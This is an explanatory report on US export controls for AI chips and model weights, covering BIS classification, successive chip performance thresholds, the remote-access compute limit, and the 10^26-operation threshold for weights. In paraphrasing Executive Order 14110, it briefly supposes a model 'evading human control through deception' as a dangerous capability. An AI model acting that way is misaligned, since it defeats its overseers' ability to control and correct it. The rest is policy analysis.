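# Capability thresholds for AI models in US export controls, and how the Commerce Department could adopt them by rule

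## How US export controls classify items, and where AI models stand

Export controls are government rules on what may leave a country, who may receive it and what the recipient may do with it. Three US departments share this work (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Treasury runs economic sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department covers "dual-use" items, which are commercial products that also have military uses. Congress gave the Commerce Department its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises those powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify what needs a licence, for which country and for which customer.

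BIS controls most items through a public list whose entries set technical parameters, such as speed or precision. Exporters check their products against these entries. BIS has controlled advanced AI chips this way since October 2022, but it has done so for AI models only once. Entry 4E091, created in January 2025, covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain models, based on how much computation their training took. BIS never enforced the entry, removed it in November 2026, and has not replaced it. One possible replacement is a capability threshold, which would control models based on what they can be shown to do, such as completing a defined cyberattack in a test.

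### Coverage and classification

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out 29 numbered steps for exporters. Most depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip used to train and run AI models, is a convenient example.

The exporter first determines whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* says an item qualifies if it is of US origin, ships from the United States, is foreign-made but contains more than a small share of US content, or is the "direct product" of certain US technology or equipment. Items under the sole control of another federal agency are excluded. So is technology or software that is already public, with a few exceptions, mainly for encryption. An H100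 is hardware that is not under another agency's sole control, so it is subject to the EAR. It would still be subject to the EAR if it were made abroad and shipped from there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the direct-product rule for advanced computing items still applies to destinations worldwide.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, and every entry on it has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The bureau's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read these numbers. The H100, for example, falls under 3A090. The 3 places it in electronics, one of ten categories that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). The A stands for equipment and components, while B stands for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and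 E for technology. The remaining digits indicate the reason for the control and distinguish neighbouring entries. BIS had classified model weights under 4E091, which placed them in the computers category as technology rather than software.

The technical parameters are in the entry's list of items controlled. The main one for 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A manufacturer can calculate TPP from the chip's specifications.

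Exporters classify their own products. A company may ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling, and BIS must give one, but a company that classifies its product wrongly still needs whatever licence the right entry requires. A workable parameter therefore has to be something a company can establish before it ships the product. Companies can easily do this for a chip's total processing performance (TPP), but it is much less clear that they could do it for a model's capability.

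Many products match no entry. Those subject to the EAR are classified as EAR99, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes as a "basket" for items not specified elsewhere. An EAR99 item can usually be exported without a licence, but the controls on restricted customers and uses still apply. BIS also has a holding category, the 0Y521 series, for items it wants to control while it decides whether to give them a permanent entry.

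### Reason for control and destination

Each entry carries one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology, nuclear nonproliferation or anti-terrorism. Each reason usually corresponds to a column in the Commerce Country Chart, which lists countries by row. An X in that column of a country's row means the exporter needs a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) illustrates this with a hypothetical $10,000 item that is classified under a made-up entry, 2A000.a, and is being shipped to Chad. BIS controls the item for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X in the relevant national-security column but not in the anti-terrorism column, so the sale needs a licence on national-security grounds unless an exception covers it. The entry's exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply because its limit is $5,000. Another exception might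 apply, and the exporter has to check its conditions.

The H100's licence requirements are found differently, because some entries refer the exporter to another part of the regulations. For advanced chips that part is section 742.6, where the reason for control is regional stability, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The digits 090 fall in the block that BIS reserves for national security, so the number is only a rough guide to the reason for control. An H100 needs a licence for countries in BIS's country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo and includes China.

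On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it regards as likely places for chips to be diverted, to the list of destinations that require a licence (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception only for deals among preapproved entities, although BIS does not name the country in its own summary of the rule. The destination therefore triggers a licence requirement for an H100 bound for a Malaysian company but not for the same chip bound for Germany.

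### End users, end uses and deemed exports

The controls described so far are list-based. BIS describes a product, and the description and destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. End-use and end-user controls depend on who will receive the item and how it will be used. They cover denied buyers, weapons programmes and military-intelligence services. Unless BIS provides otherwise, they apply to every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, which no list entry describes.

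BIS can also combine the two, as it has for chips. An H100 going to Germany needs a licence if it is for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter also needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give such companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s, which works out at 16,000 TPP per chip.

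A control like this depends on what the exporter knows, which a specification sheet doesn't show. BIS expects exporters to investigate "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and warns them against deliberately staying ignorant. Commentators differ somewhat on what happens when a data centre operator won't identify its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) treats the refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Holland & Knight reads the rule more strictly, as a presumption that the exporter knows of the forbidden use. If an operator that bought its chips for permitted customers later starts to serve restricted ones above the threshold, it needs authorisation at that point.

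Under several of its end-use controls, BIS can tell a company by letter that particular items now need a licence because the risk of a forbidden use is too high, without waiting for the company to work this out itself. Trade lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. It binds the company that receives it, and BIS can send it without publishing a rule.

The EAR also cover releases inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. For example, a chip designer may need a licence to show controlled design files to a foreign engineer in its California office. AI developers employ many foreign researchers, so any control on models could also restrict what they can share with their own staff.

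### Exceptions and licence review

An exporter that needs a licence under the list does not always have to apply for one. The EAR contain licence exceptions, which are standing permissions whose conditions depend on the item, the country, the recipient and the use. They apply mainly to list-based requirements. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), no exception overrides a denial order, and exceptions to the end-use controls and embargoes are few and specific. The November 2026 rule removed two exceptions that dated from January 2025, one for AI and one for chips of low processing performance, and kept one for advanced-computing manufacturing. An H100 exporter that qualifies for no exception has to apply to BIS for a licence or give up the sale.

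BIS then reviews the application under a policy it has usually announced beforehand. It may presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. For model weights under 4E091, BIS required a licence for every destination but presumed approval for a short list of allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and presumed denial for nearly everyone else (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). For the new data-centre control, it decides case by case.

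The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also change how it reviews licence applications without changing how items are classified. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the treatment of applications for certain semiconductors by amending three parts of the EAR, none of which contains the Commerce Control List. Likewise, a threshold for AI models would determine only which models need a licence, and BIS could make that licence routine or nearly unobtainable without changing the threshold.

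### Weights, compute and capability

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. A toy model that prices a house at $3,000 per square metre plus $20,000 has two weights, 3,000 and 20,000. A large language model has billions, stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet, as the US company Anthropic does with Claude. Export law treats the two differently because published technology and software generally fall outside the EAR, and BIS expressly left published weights out of 4E091. A new entry with the same exclusion would cover only closed models, however capable open ones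 became.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. BIS set the threshold for 4E091 at 10^26 operations. An H100's 16,000 TPP at a bit length of 16 corresponds to a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days, and 750, the threshold in the data-centre control, would need a little over four years. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so they would take longer.

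A capability is something a model can do when tested. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the kind that drew the government's attention in June 2026 was finding previously unknown software flaws ("zero-day" vulnerabilities) and writing working code to exploit them.

Compute and capability are the two candidate measures for a control on models. Compute is easier to administer because a developer can add it up from its own records, even before training ends. A capability threshold would more directly address the underlying concern, which is what the finished model could do for a hostile intelligence service or a weapons programme, but it would require someone to decide which tests count and what result is too high.

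### The missing threshold

Since 19 November 2026, no ECCN has named model weights. A closed US model would therefore most naturally be classified as EAR99, unless an entry written for another purpose describes it. This classification assumes that the model is an "item", which lawyers dispute. They also dispute whether remote use of a model is an export.

BIS also has not published a rule that says which capabilities would bring a model under control. The November rule refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", or "SI", because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with it, and the new term implies no particular level of ability. BIS justifies the rule partly by what advanced models could do, citing weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, but it regulates the computing power of chips.

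In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that two of its models needed a licence, but it published no criteria that other developers could apply to their own models. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish them in the 0Y521 holding category so that all developers know the threshold.

The main dates, from the statute to the present gap, are these:

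| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Congress enacts ECRA |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS releases its first rule on advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | BIS publishes a revised chip rule |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the rule that creates 4E091 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce that rule |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department sends its first letter to Anthropic |
| 26 June 2026 | The Commerce Department sends a second letter |
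| 19 November 2026 | The removal of 4E091 takes effect |

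## Performance thresholds for AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The chip rules are the closest precedent for a threshold on models, and BIS has revised them several times. In some cases, a chip just below the threshold proved nearly as useful as one above it. In others, the companies that had to apply the threshold could not tell whether a chip was above or below it.

### Interconnect speed and the chips built around it

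The rule of 7 October 2022 created entry 3A090 and required a licence to send chips covered by that entry to China. The entry covered a chip only if its processing performance, calculated in the same way as TPP, was at least 4,800 and its interconnect could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. The interconnect is the link over which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Its speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep passing results to one another.

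The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified these numbers by what Chinese users might do with the computing power. Looking back in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the agency cited military modernisation, weapons design calculations and mass surveillance. The threshold was a proxy from the start, because a chip's specifications don't show whether it will be used for any of these purposes.

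Nvidia's A100, a common training chip at the time, performed 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 8 gives 4,992, slightly over the limit, and the chip's interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one of the two specifications. It built the A800 for Chinese customers with the A100's processing speed and a 400-gigabyte interconnect, then made a similar version of the H100 called the H800. Nvidia could sell both to China without a licence.

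In October 2023, a year after its first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted more chips. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it had learned these chips were nearly as useful for training AI models as the ones it already controlled.

### Total processing performance and performance density

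The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the interconnect speed criterion in entry 3A090 with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reported. A chip now fell under the main part of 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more, however slowly it communicated with other chips.

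The TPP formula counts a multiply-accumulate (one multiplication and one addition) as two operations. Counted this way, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. In 16-bit arithmetic, it performs about half as many operations on numbers twice as long, which gives about the same TPP. BIS also sets conditions for the calculation, such as excluding the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

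If the entry had limited only TPP, sellers could have avoided it by selling several small chips in place of one large one. To prevent this, the entry also covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced transistors.

A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 8,000 and 800 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 10. Its maker could split the design into four chips of 200 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 2,000. Each would be well below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 10, so it would still need a licence. The maker could avoid the licence requirement only by spreading the same performance over more silicon, which makes the chips costlier and less efficient.

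BIS added a lower band for chips that came close to these limits. Mondaq called it a "gray zone", in which a seller had to notify BIS beforehand and might face a licence requirement later. The rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China to 43 countries, because BIS worried about chips reaching China through intermediaries.

Nvidia also designed its H20 to fall just below the new thresholds. The lower band began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of modest performance density, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It was much slower than an H100 at arithmetic, but it could move data in and out of memory faster. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory, whose speed often limits how fast a finished model runs.

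In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put controls on high-bandwidth memory itself, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS explained that advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth this memory provides. The same rule added eight red flags to help exporters spot suspicious orders. In it, BIS acknowledged that controls calibrated to spare ordinary trade tend to be more complex than broad ones, and 3A090 had become more complex in this way over the previous two years.

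### When the manufacturer cannot check the number

Many chips come from foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs and rely largely on those companies for the chips' performance figures. A company designing chips for a restricted Chinese buyer has a reason to understate those figures.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first told foundries, in October 2023 guidance, to treat more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign that a product probably needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed. By January 2025 BIS had found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts sometimes barred the foundry from examining the design file, and performance could be hard to work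 out even with the file.

The January 2025 rule shifted the burden of proof to exporters. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or a more advanced one, the rule presumes that the chip falls under 3A090 and is meant for data centres. The exporter can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, if the designer meets set criteria, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms at packaging that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS preferred to rely on the manufacturing process and transistor count because companies could verify them. A foundry knows which process it used and can establish the transistor count with the packaging company.

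This test is cruder than TPP. Some chips made with advanced processes, such as phone processors, have nothing to do with AI, so the rule needs to offer ways out of the presumption. BIS has kept adjusting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) pushed back an April 2026 cut-off date in the presumption, and the November 2026 rule then narrowed the ways out for designers in certain places. Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered in Israel, among other countries, can no longer qualify under the set criteria and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

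### A threshold that moves, and one drawn around existing products

All these limits were fixed numbers, and chips kept getting faster. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The United States would sell China only chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip China could make at commercial scale. The limit would rise as Chinese chips improved.

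BIS would define each step by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, using a yearly assessment from the intelligence agencies. A second limit would cap China's total computing power, from domestic and imported chips, at 10% of the US total. Moolenaar argued that a limit tied to US technology, such as permission to sell the fourth-best American chip, would let Chinese AI develop much faster. He wanted Chinese companies to keep depending on American hardware but gain little from it. He cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while US companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips.

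The proposal deals with obsolescence better than a fixed number does, but it needs information that BIS may not have. Someone would have to judge what China can make "at scale", and the letter does not quantify a marginal improvement. An exporter could apply the resulting limit on chip performance once BIS published it, but could not calculate the 10% limit, because that depends on everyone else's sales and on Chinese production.

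In January 2026, BIS eased its licensing policy for some chips exported from the United States to users in China and Macau. These exports still need a licence, but BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule text in the Federal Register (2026) lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, only 81 below the limit, so BIS appears to have set the limit to include products already on the market.

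The rule also discourages companies from designing new chips to the line, since it covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. Sellers have to meet several other conditions:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them.
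- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, by sample if it chooses, to confirm the performance in the licence application.

The laboratory requirement suggests that BIS no longer wanted to rely on the seller's specification alone, even for well-known chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. Before export, it checks TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, which BIS had dropped from the entry in 2023.

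### The November 2026 limit on rented computing power

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in another country. The November 2026 data-centre control addresses this by limiting the computing power available to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Lawyers disagree about whether renting out computing power is an export.

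The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the relevant chips. For H100s the arithmetic is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96. A data centre could therefore provide 757 of them, with a combined TPP of 11,984,824, and stay below the limit. One more brings the total to 12,000,656. The National Law Review (2026) has made the same calculation for other chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
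|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

BIS had included a volume limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, the unenforced January 2025 rule that also created 4E091. That rule let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That was about 1,700 H100s. The new limit is less than half as high and applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, rather than to chips delivered.

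#### Who must know what

The control depends on what the seller knows, and under the EAR knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The seller therefore has to find out how the data centre screens its customers, and whether restricted parties indirectly own or control them.

At the time of sale, the seller must warn the data-centre operator that a later change of customers can also require a licence. Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that applying by that date isn't enough, and that the rule doesn't define "significant". According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS probably means the 12 million limit.

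The inquiry can also extend to a customer's own customers. If a German company rents computing power in Norway to train a model for a Chinese company, BIS counts this as indirect access by the Chinese company. BIS also counts it as indirect access if the German company merely provides a model to the Chinese one, so a rule about chips can affect who gets to use a model.

#### What counts towards the total

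An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting work between "linked data centres", because the rule counts them together. These are facilities connected physically or digitally so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. If one site provides a Chinese company with 7 million TPP and a linked site provides 6 million, the total of 13 million exceeds the limit. If the sites weren't linked, they would be counted separately and each would be below the limit.

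Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule on whether to add the amounts together when one data centre provides 7 million TPP to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. This is a serious gap for a numerical threshold, because people can agree on the TPP of each chip and still disagree about the total.

A smaller data centre may need a licence under an older control, which has no minimum amount of computing power. BIS now interprets its 2023 restriction on exports "for" a restricted company to cover data centres where that company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. The control applies to a facility that rents 500 H100s, its entire stock, to one Chinese company, even though their aggregate TPP is only about 7.9 million. BIS says the restriction has always meant this and asks companies that violated it to come forward. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers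 the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

The data-centre limit does not apply to computing power provided only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The software must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Software that generates new content does not qualify, and the exporter must report the arrangement.

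This exemption comes closer than anything else in the chip rules to regulating AI by what it does, but it relies on a description of the software's purpose and includes no test of its ability. An operator that ran a shop's recommendations and also trained a chatbot on the same chips would lose the exemption, however weak the chatbot was.

### What carries over to models

Developers would probably design models around a capability threshold, as Nvidia designed chips around the export limits. If BIS controlled models that completed a certain share of a set of cyberattacks, a developer could train its model to score just under that share, or suppress the tested skills and leave closely related ones intact. The 2023 notification band seems the easiest of BIS's countermeasures to apply to models. A developer whose model scored close to the threshold would have to notify BIS before exporting it,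 and BIS could examine the model without foreseeing every way around the test.

A fixed threshold for models would also become outdated, as the one for chips did. The A100 only just exceeded the October 2022 limit of 4,800, while Nvidia's B300 scores more than eleven times that limit. A model threshold would come to cover abilities that were once rare but had since become common. If open-weight models had those abilities too, restricting closed models would do little to keep the abilities from anyone. Regular revision along the lines of Moolenaar's proposal would help, but developers would have to plan a model without knowing which limit would apply when they finished it.

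The foundry rule is a precedent for regulating when direct measurement is difficult. BIS could presume that any model trained with more than a stated amount of computation exceeds the capability threshold, unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer is well placed to do this because it has the model and knows the most about it. But showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than rebutting the foundry rule's presumption, which a foundry can do with evidence as definite as a transistor count.

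The chip precedent is little help in measuring what a model can do. Nvidia can calculate the TPP of an H100 from its specification before making the first one, and a laboratory can check a few chips from a batch because they share a design. The foundry rule shows that the specification has to be accurate, but an accurate one is enough to determine whether a chip meets the threshold. Nobody can calculate from a model's specification or weights whether it can carry out a particular cyberattack. The developer has to test the model on the task, and the result can depend on the instructions, tools and number of attempts the developer allows. If the model fails, someone with a better method may still succeed with the same weights.

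## Training compute as a threshold for AI models, 2023 to 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, described dangerous AI models by what they could do, but it used training compute to determine which developers had to report to the government. BIS based two proposed rules on the order in 2024, then used the order's main threshold, 10^26 operations, in entry 4E091.

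### The executive order and the proposals of 2024

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in a wide range of settings, and performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks included making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model from the definition.

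A developer would struggle to apply this definition to a model it has not trained yet, but the order asked for reports on planned training as well as training under way. It told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, a developer had to report a model if training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The lower figure was presumably meant to cover small, specialised models that could be as worrying as large general ones. Reports had to cover the training, the protection of the weights and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things.

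In January 2024 BIS drew on both parts of the order to propose that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. A model would have been covered if it could help with such things as finding vulnerabilities or deceiving people into giving up passwords, and if it either met the technical conditions for a dual-use foundation model or had other technical parameters of concern. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately. Cloud companies can measure how much computing power a customer rents but usually cannot test the customer's model, so they would have relied largely on those conditions to decide what to report.

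The second proposal, in September 2024, called for quarterly reports from developers. BIS repeated the order's definition, but a company had to report if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. BIS would get information about the model's capabilities only afterwards, when it asked the company for its red-team results.

BIS had not finalised either proposal when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The developer proposal was meant to carry out that order. The cloud proposal rested on both that order and one Trump had signed in January 2021, so it lost only part of its basis.

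### Why BIS chose 10^26 operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, had appeared five days before the revocation and used the same number for 4E091. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute. BIS wrote that researchers disagreed about whether parameters or data mattered more, but generally agreed that more compute goes with better performance if the architecture stays the same. It added that developers set a compute budget before they start training.

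The condition about architecture weakens the argument. In the same preamble, BIS said that developers of closed models had made proprietary advances that got more capability out of the same compute. If so, two models trained with 10^26 operations could differ considerably in capability, and later models would probably do more than earlier ones. BIS said that better measures of capability might become available and that it would consider them.

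BIS chose 10^26 operations as the threshold partly because it thought controls on smaller models would fail, since companies already stored the weights of those models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected "the next generation" of models, at 10^26 operations, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier. BIS said it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. It made no such statement about closed models, but calling models of this size "the next generation" suggests it thought they were still to come.

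### Counting the operations

The entry's term for the weights was "parameters". The count of operations included later training, such as fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model), but excluded collecting and curating the training data.

A common formula gives a good estimate for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce its output. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

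Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 = 1.002 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold. If the developer had stopped at 16.6 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.96 × 10^25 and the entry would not have covered the model, although the two versions would be almost indistinguishable in use. Fine-tuning the second version with another 5 × 10^23 operations would then have taken it over the threshold.

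*Compute-intensive models*, an online table of training runs, applies the formula to the largest version of Llama 3, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. Training the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than two-fifths of the threshold.

Only the parameters a model uses for each token count in the formula, and many recent models use only some of theirs. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, training it on the same data would take about 10^25 operations instead of 10^26.

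In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well the attempts scored. BIS's explanation of "operations" does not address whether the computation used to generate the attempts counts as training. Generating them can take a large share of the total computation, so two developers with identical records could have reached different conclusions about whether they needed a licence.

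### Published models and the moving threshold

BIS exempted published weights because it judged that, "for now", the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small research groups used open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies built products on them, including many of the leading translation applications. BIS also thought the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones.

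The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then used open models to set a moving lower limit for closed ones. Note 2 to the entry exempted a closed model if its training took fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. If matching the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would exceed the basic threshold but would not need a licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to steal such a model when a more powerful one was free to download.

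This brought a capability test into a rule based on compute. Applying the note required identifying the most capable published model from "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", or standard tests of AI models, and then estimating how much compute it would take to match that model. Exporters could do this themselves, relying on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or they could ask BIS for a classification. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an archived copy of the regulatory text, shows that BIS added a procedure for such requests, although that provision says "average" instead of "aggregate".

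BIS described the exemption in two ways that could lead to different results. It explained generally that 4E091 excluded closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open one, but Note 2 compared the number of operations used in training. An efficient developer might publish the world's best open model after training it with 5 × 10^25 operations, while a less efficient company uses 1.2 × 10^26 to train a closed model that performs worse. The general explanation would exempt the closed model because it is less powerful, but Note 2 would not, because training it took more operations than training the open model.

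The number of operations "needed" also depends on whose methods are assumed. Developers keep their most efficient techniques secret, so an outside estimate based on published methods could be too high. A high estimate would exempt more closed models, including some better than any published model.

### Further training of an open model

Many companies download an open model, train it further on their own data and keep the resulting weights private. Without an allowance for this, a modest amount of further training could have turned an uncontrolled model into a controlled one, because BIS also counted the compute used to train the original model.

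According to the rule's preamble, 4E091 did not cover the new weights if the further training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the Note 2 figure, whichever was higher. The 25% was therefore a share of the compute needed to match the most advanced published model, regardless of which open model the company had started from.

Suppose a developer adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26. Suppose also that this model is the most advanced one published and that matching it would take the same compute. The total of 2.15 × 10^26 is above both the basic threshold and the Note 2 figure, so the developer needs the allowance. The limit is 5 × 10^25, a quarter of 2 × 10^26, because that is higher than the fixed amount of 2 × 10^25. The developer is well within this limit and needs no licence for the new weights. A 10% limit, or 2 × 10^25, would also have been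 enough.

If the developer had added 6 × 10^25 operations instead, the allowance would not have applied and 4E091 would have covered the new weights. Starting from an older open model would not have changed the limit of 5 × 10^25 operations.

The rule set another 25% limit, with a different base, for "validated end users", data-centre companies that BIS had approved in advance to receive large numbers of chips. They needed BIS's permission to train a 4E091 model outside a list of allied countries, but they could fine-tune one outside those countries if this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train that particular model.

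Neither limit measured what the further training achieved. A company could use the permitted training to make a model much better at writing malicious code, and the new weights would still fall outside the entry.

### Models trained outside the United States

A threshold that applied only to American developers would have left foreign ones free to train similar models on American chips. BIS therefore created a new "foreign direct product" rule, which extended the EAR to the weights of a closed model above the threshold if its developer had trained it abroad on advanced chips or servers that were themselves subject to the EAR. BIS considered it impossible to train a model on more than 10^26 operations without such hardware, and it had found many foreign developers using hardware made with US technology.

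If a French company trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on H100s in Paris, it would therefore have needed US permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company, unless one of the exclusions applied. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on uncontrolled chips, or quantising it (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory), would not have removed this requirement, because the entry covers foreign-made weights even after such changes, according to AGORA's copy of the rule.

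For training in the United States, BIS added a red flag for cloud companies. If a customer headquartered outside the listed allied countries rented computing power to train a 4E091 model, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A company that ignored the red flag risked aiding a violation. The red flag partly served the aim of the January 2024 proposal, but it did not require regular reports on foreign customers.

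### Licences and security conditions

BIS worried about weights because they are easy to copy and a leak cannot be undone. It wrote that a terrorist organisation that obtained the weights once could keep the model's full abilities permanently. It therefore adopted a presumption of denial for licences to export weights to most of the world.

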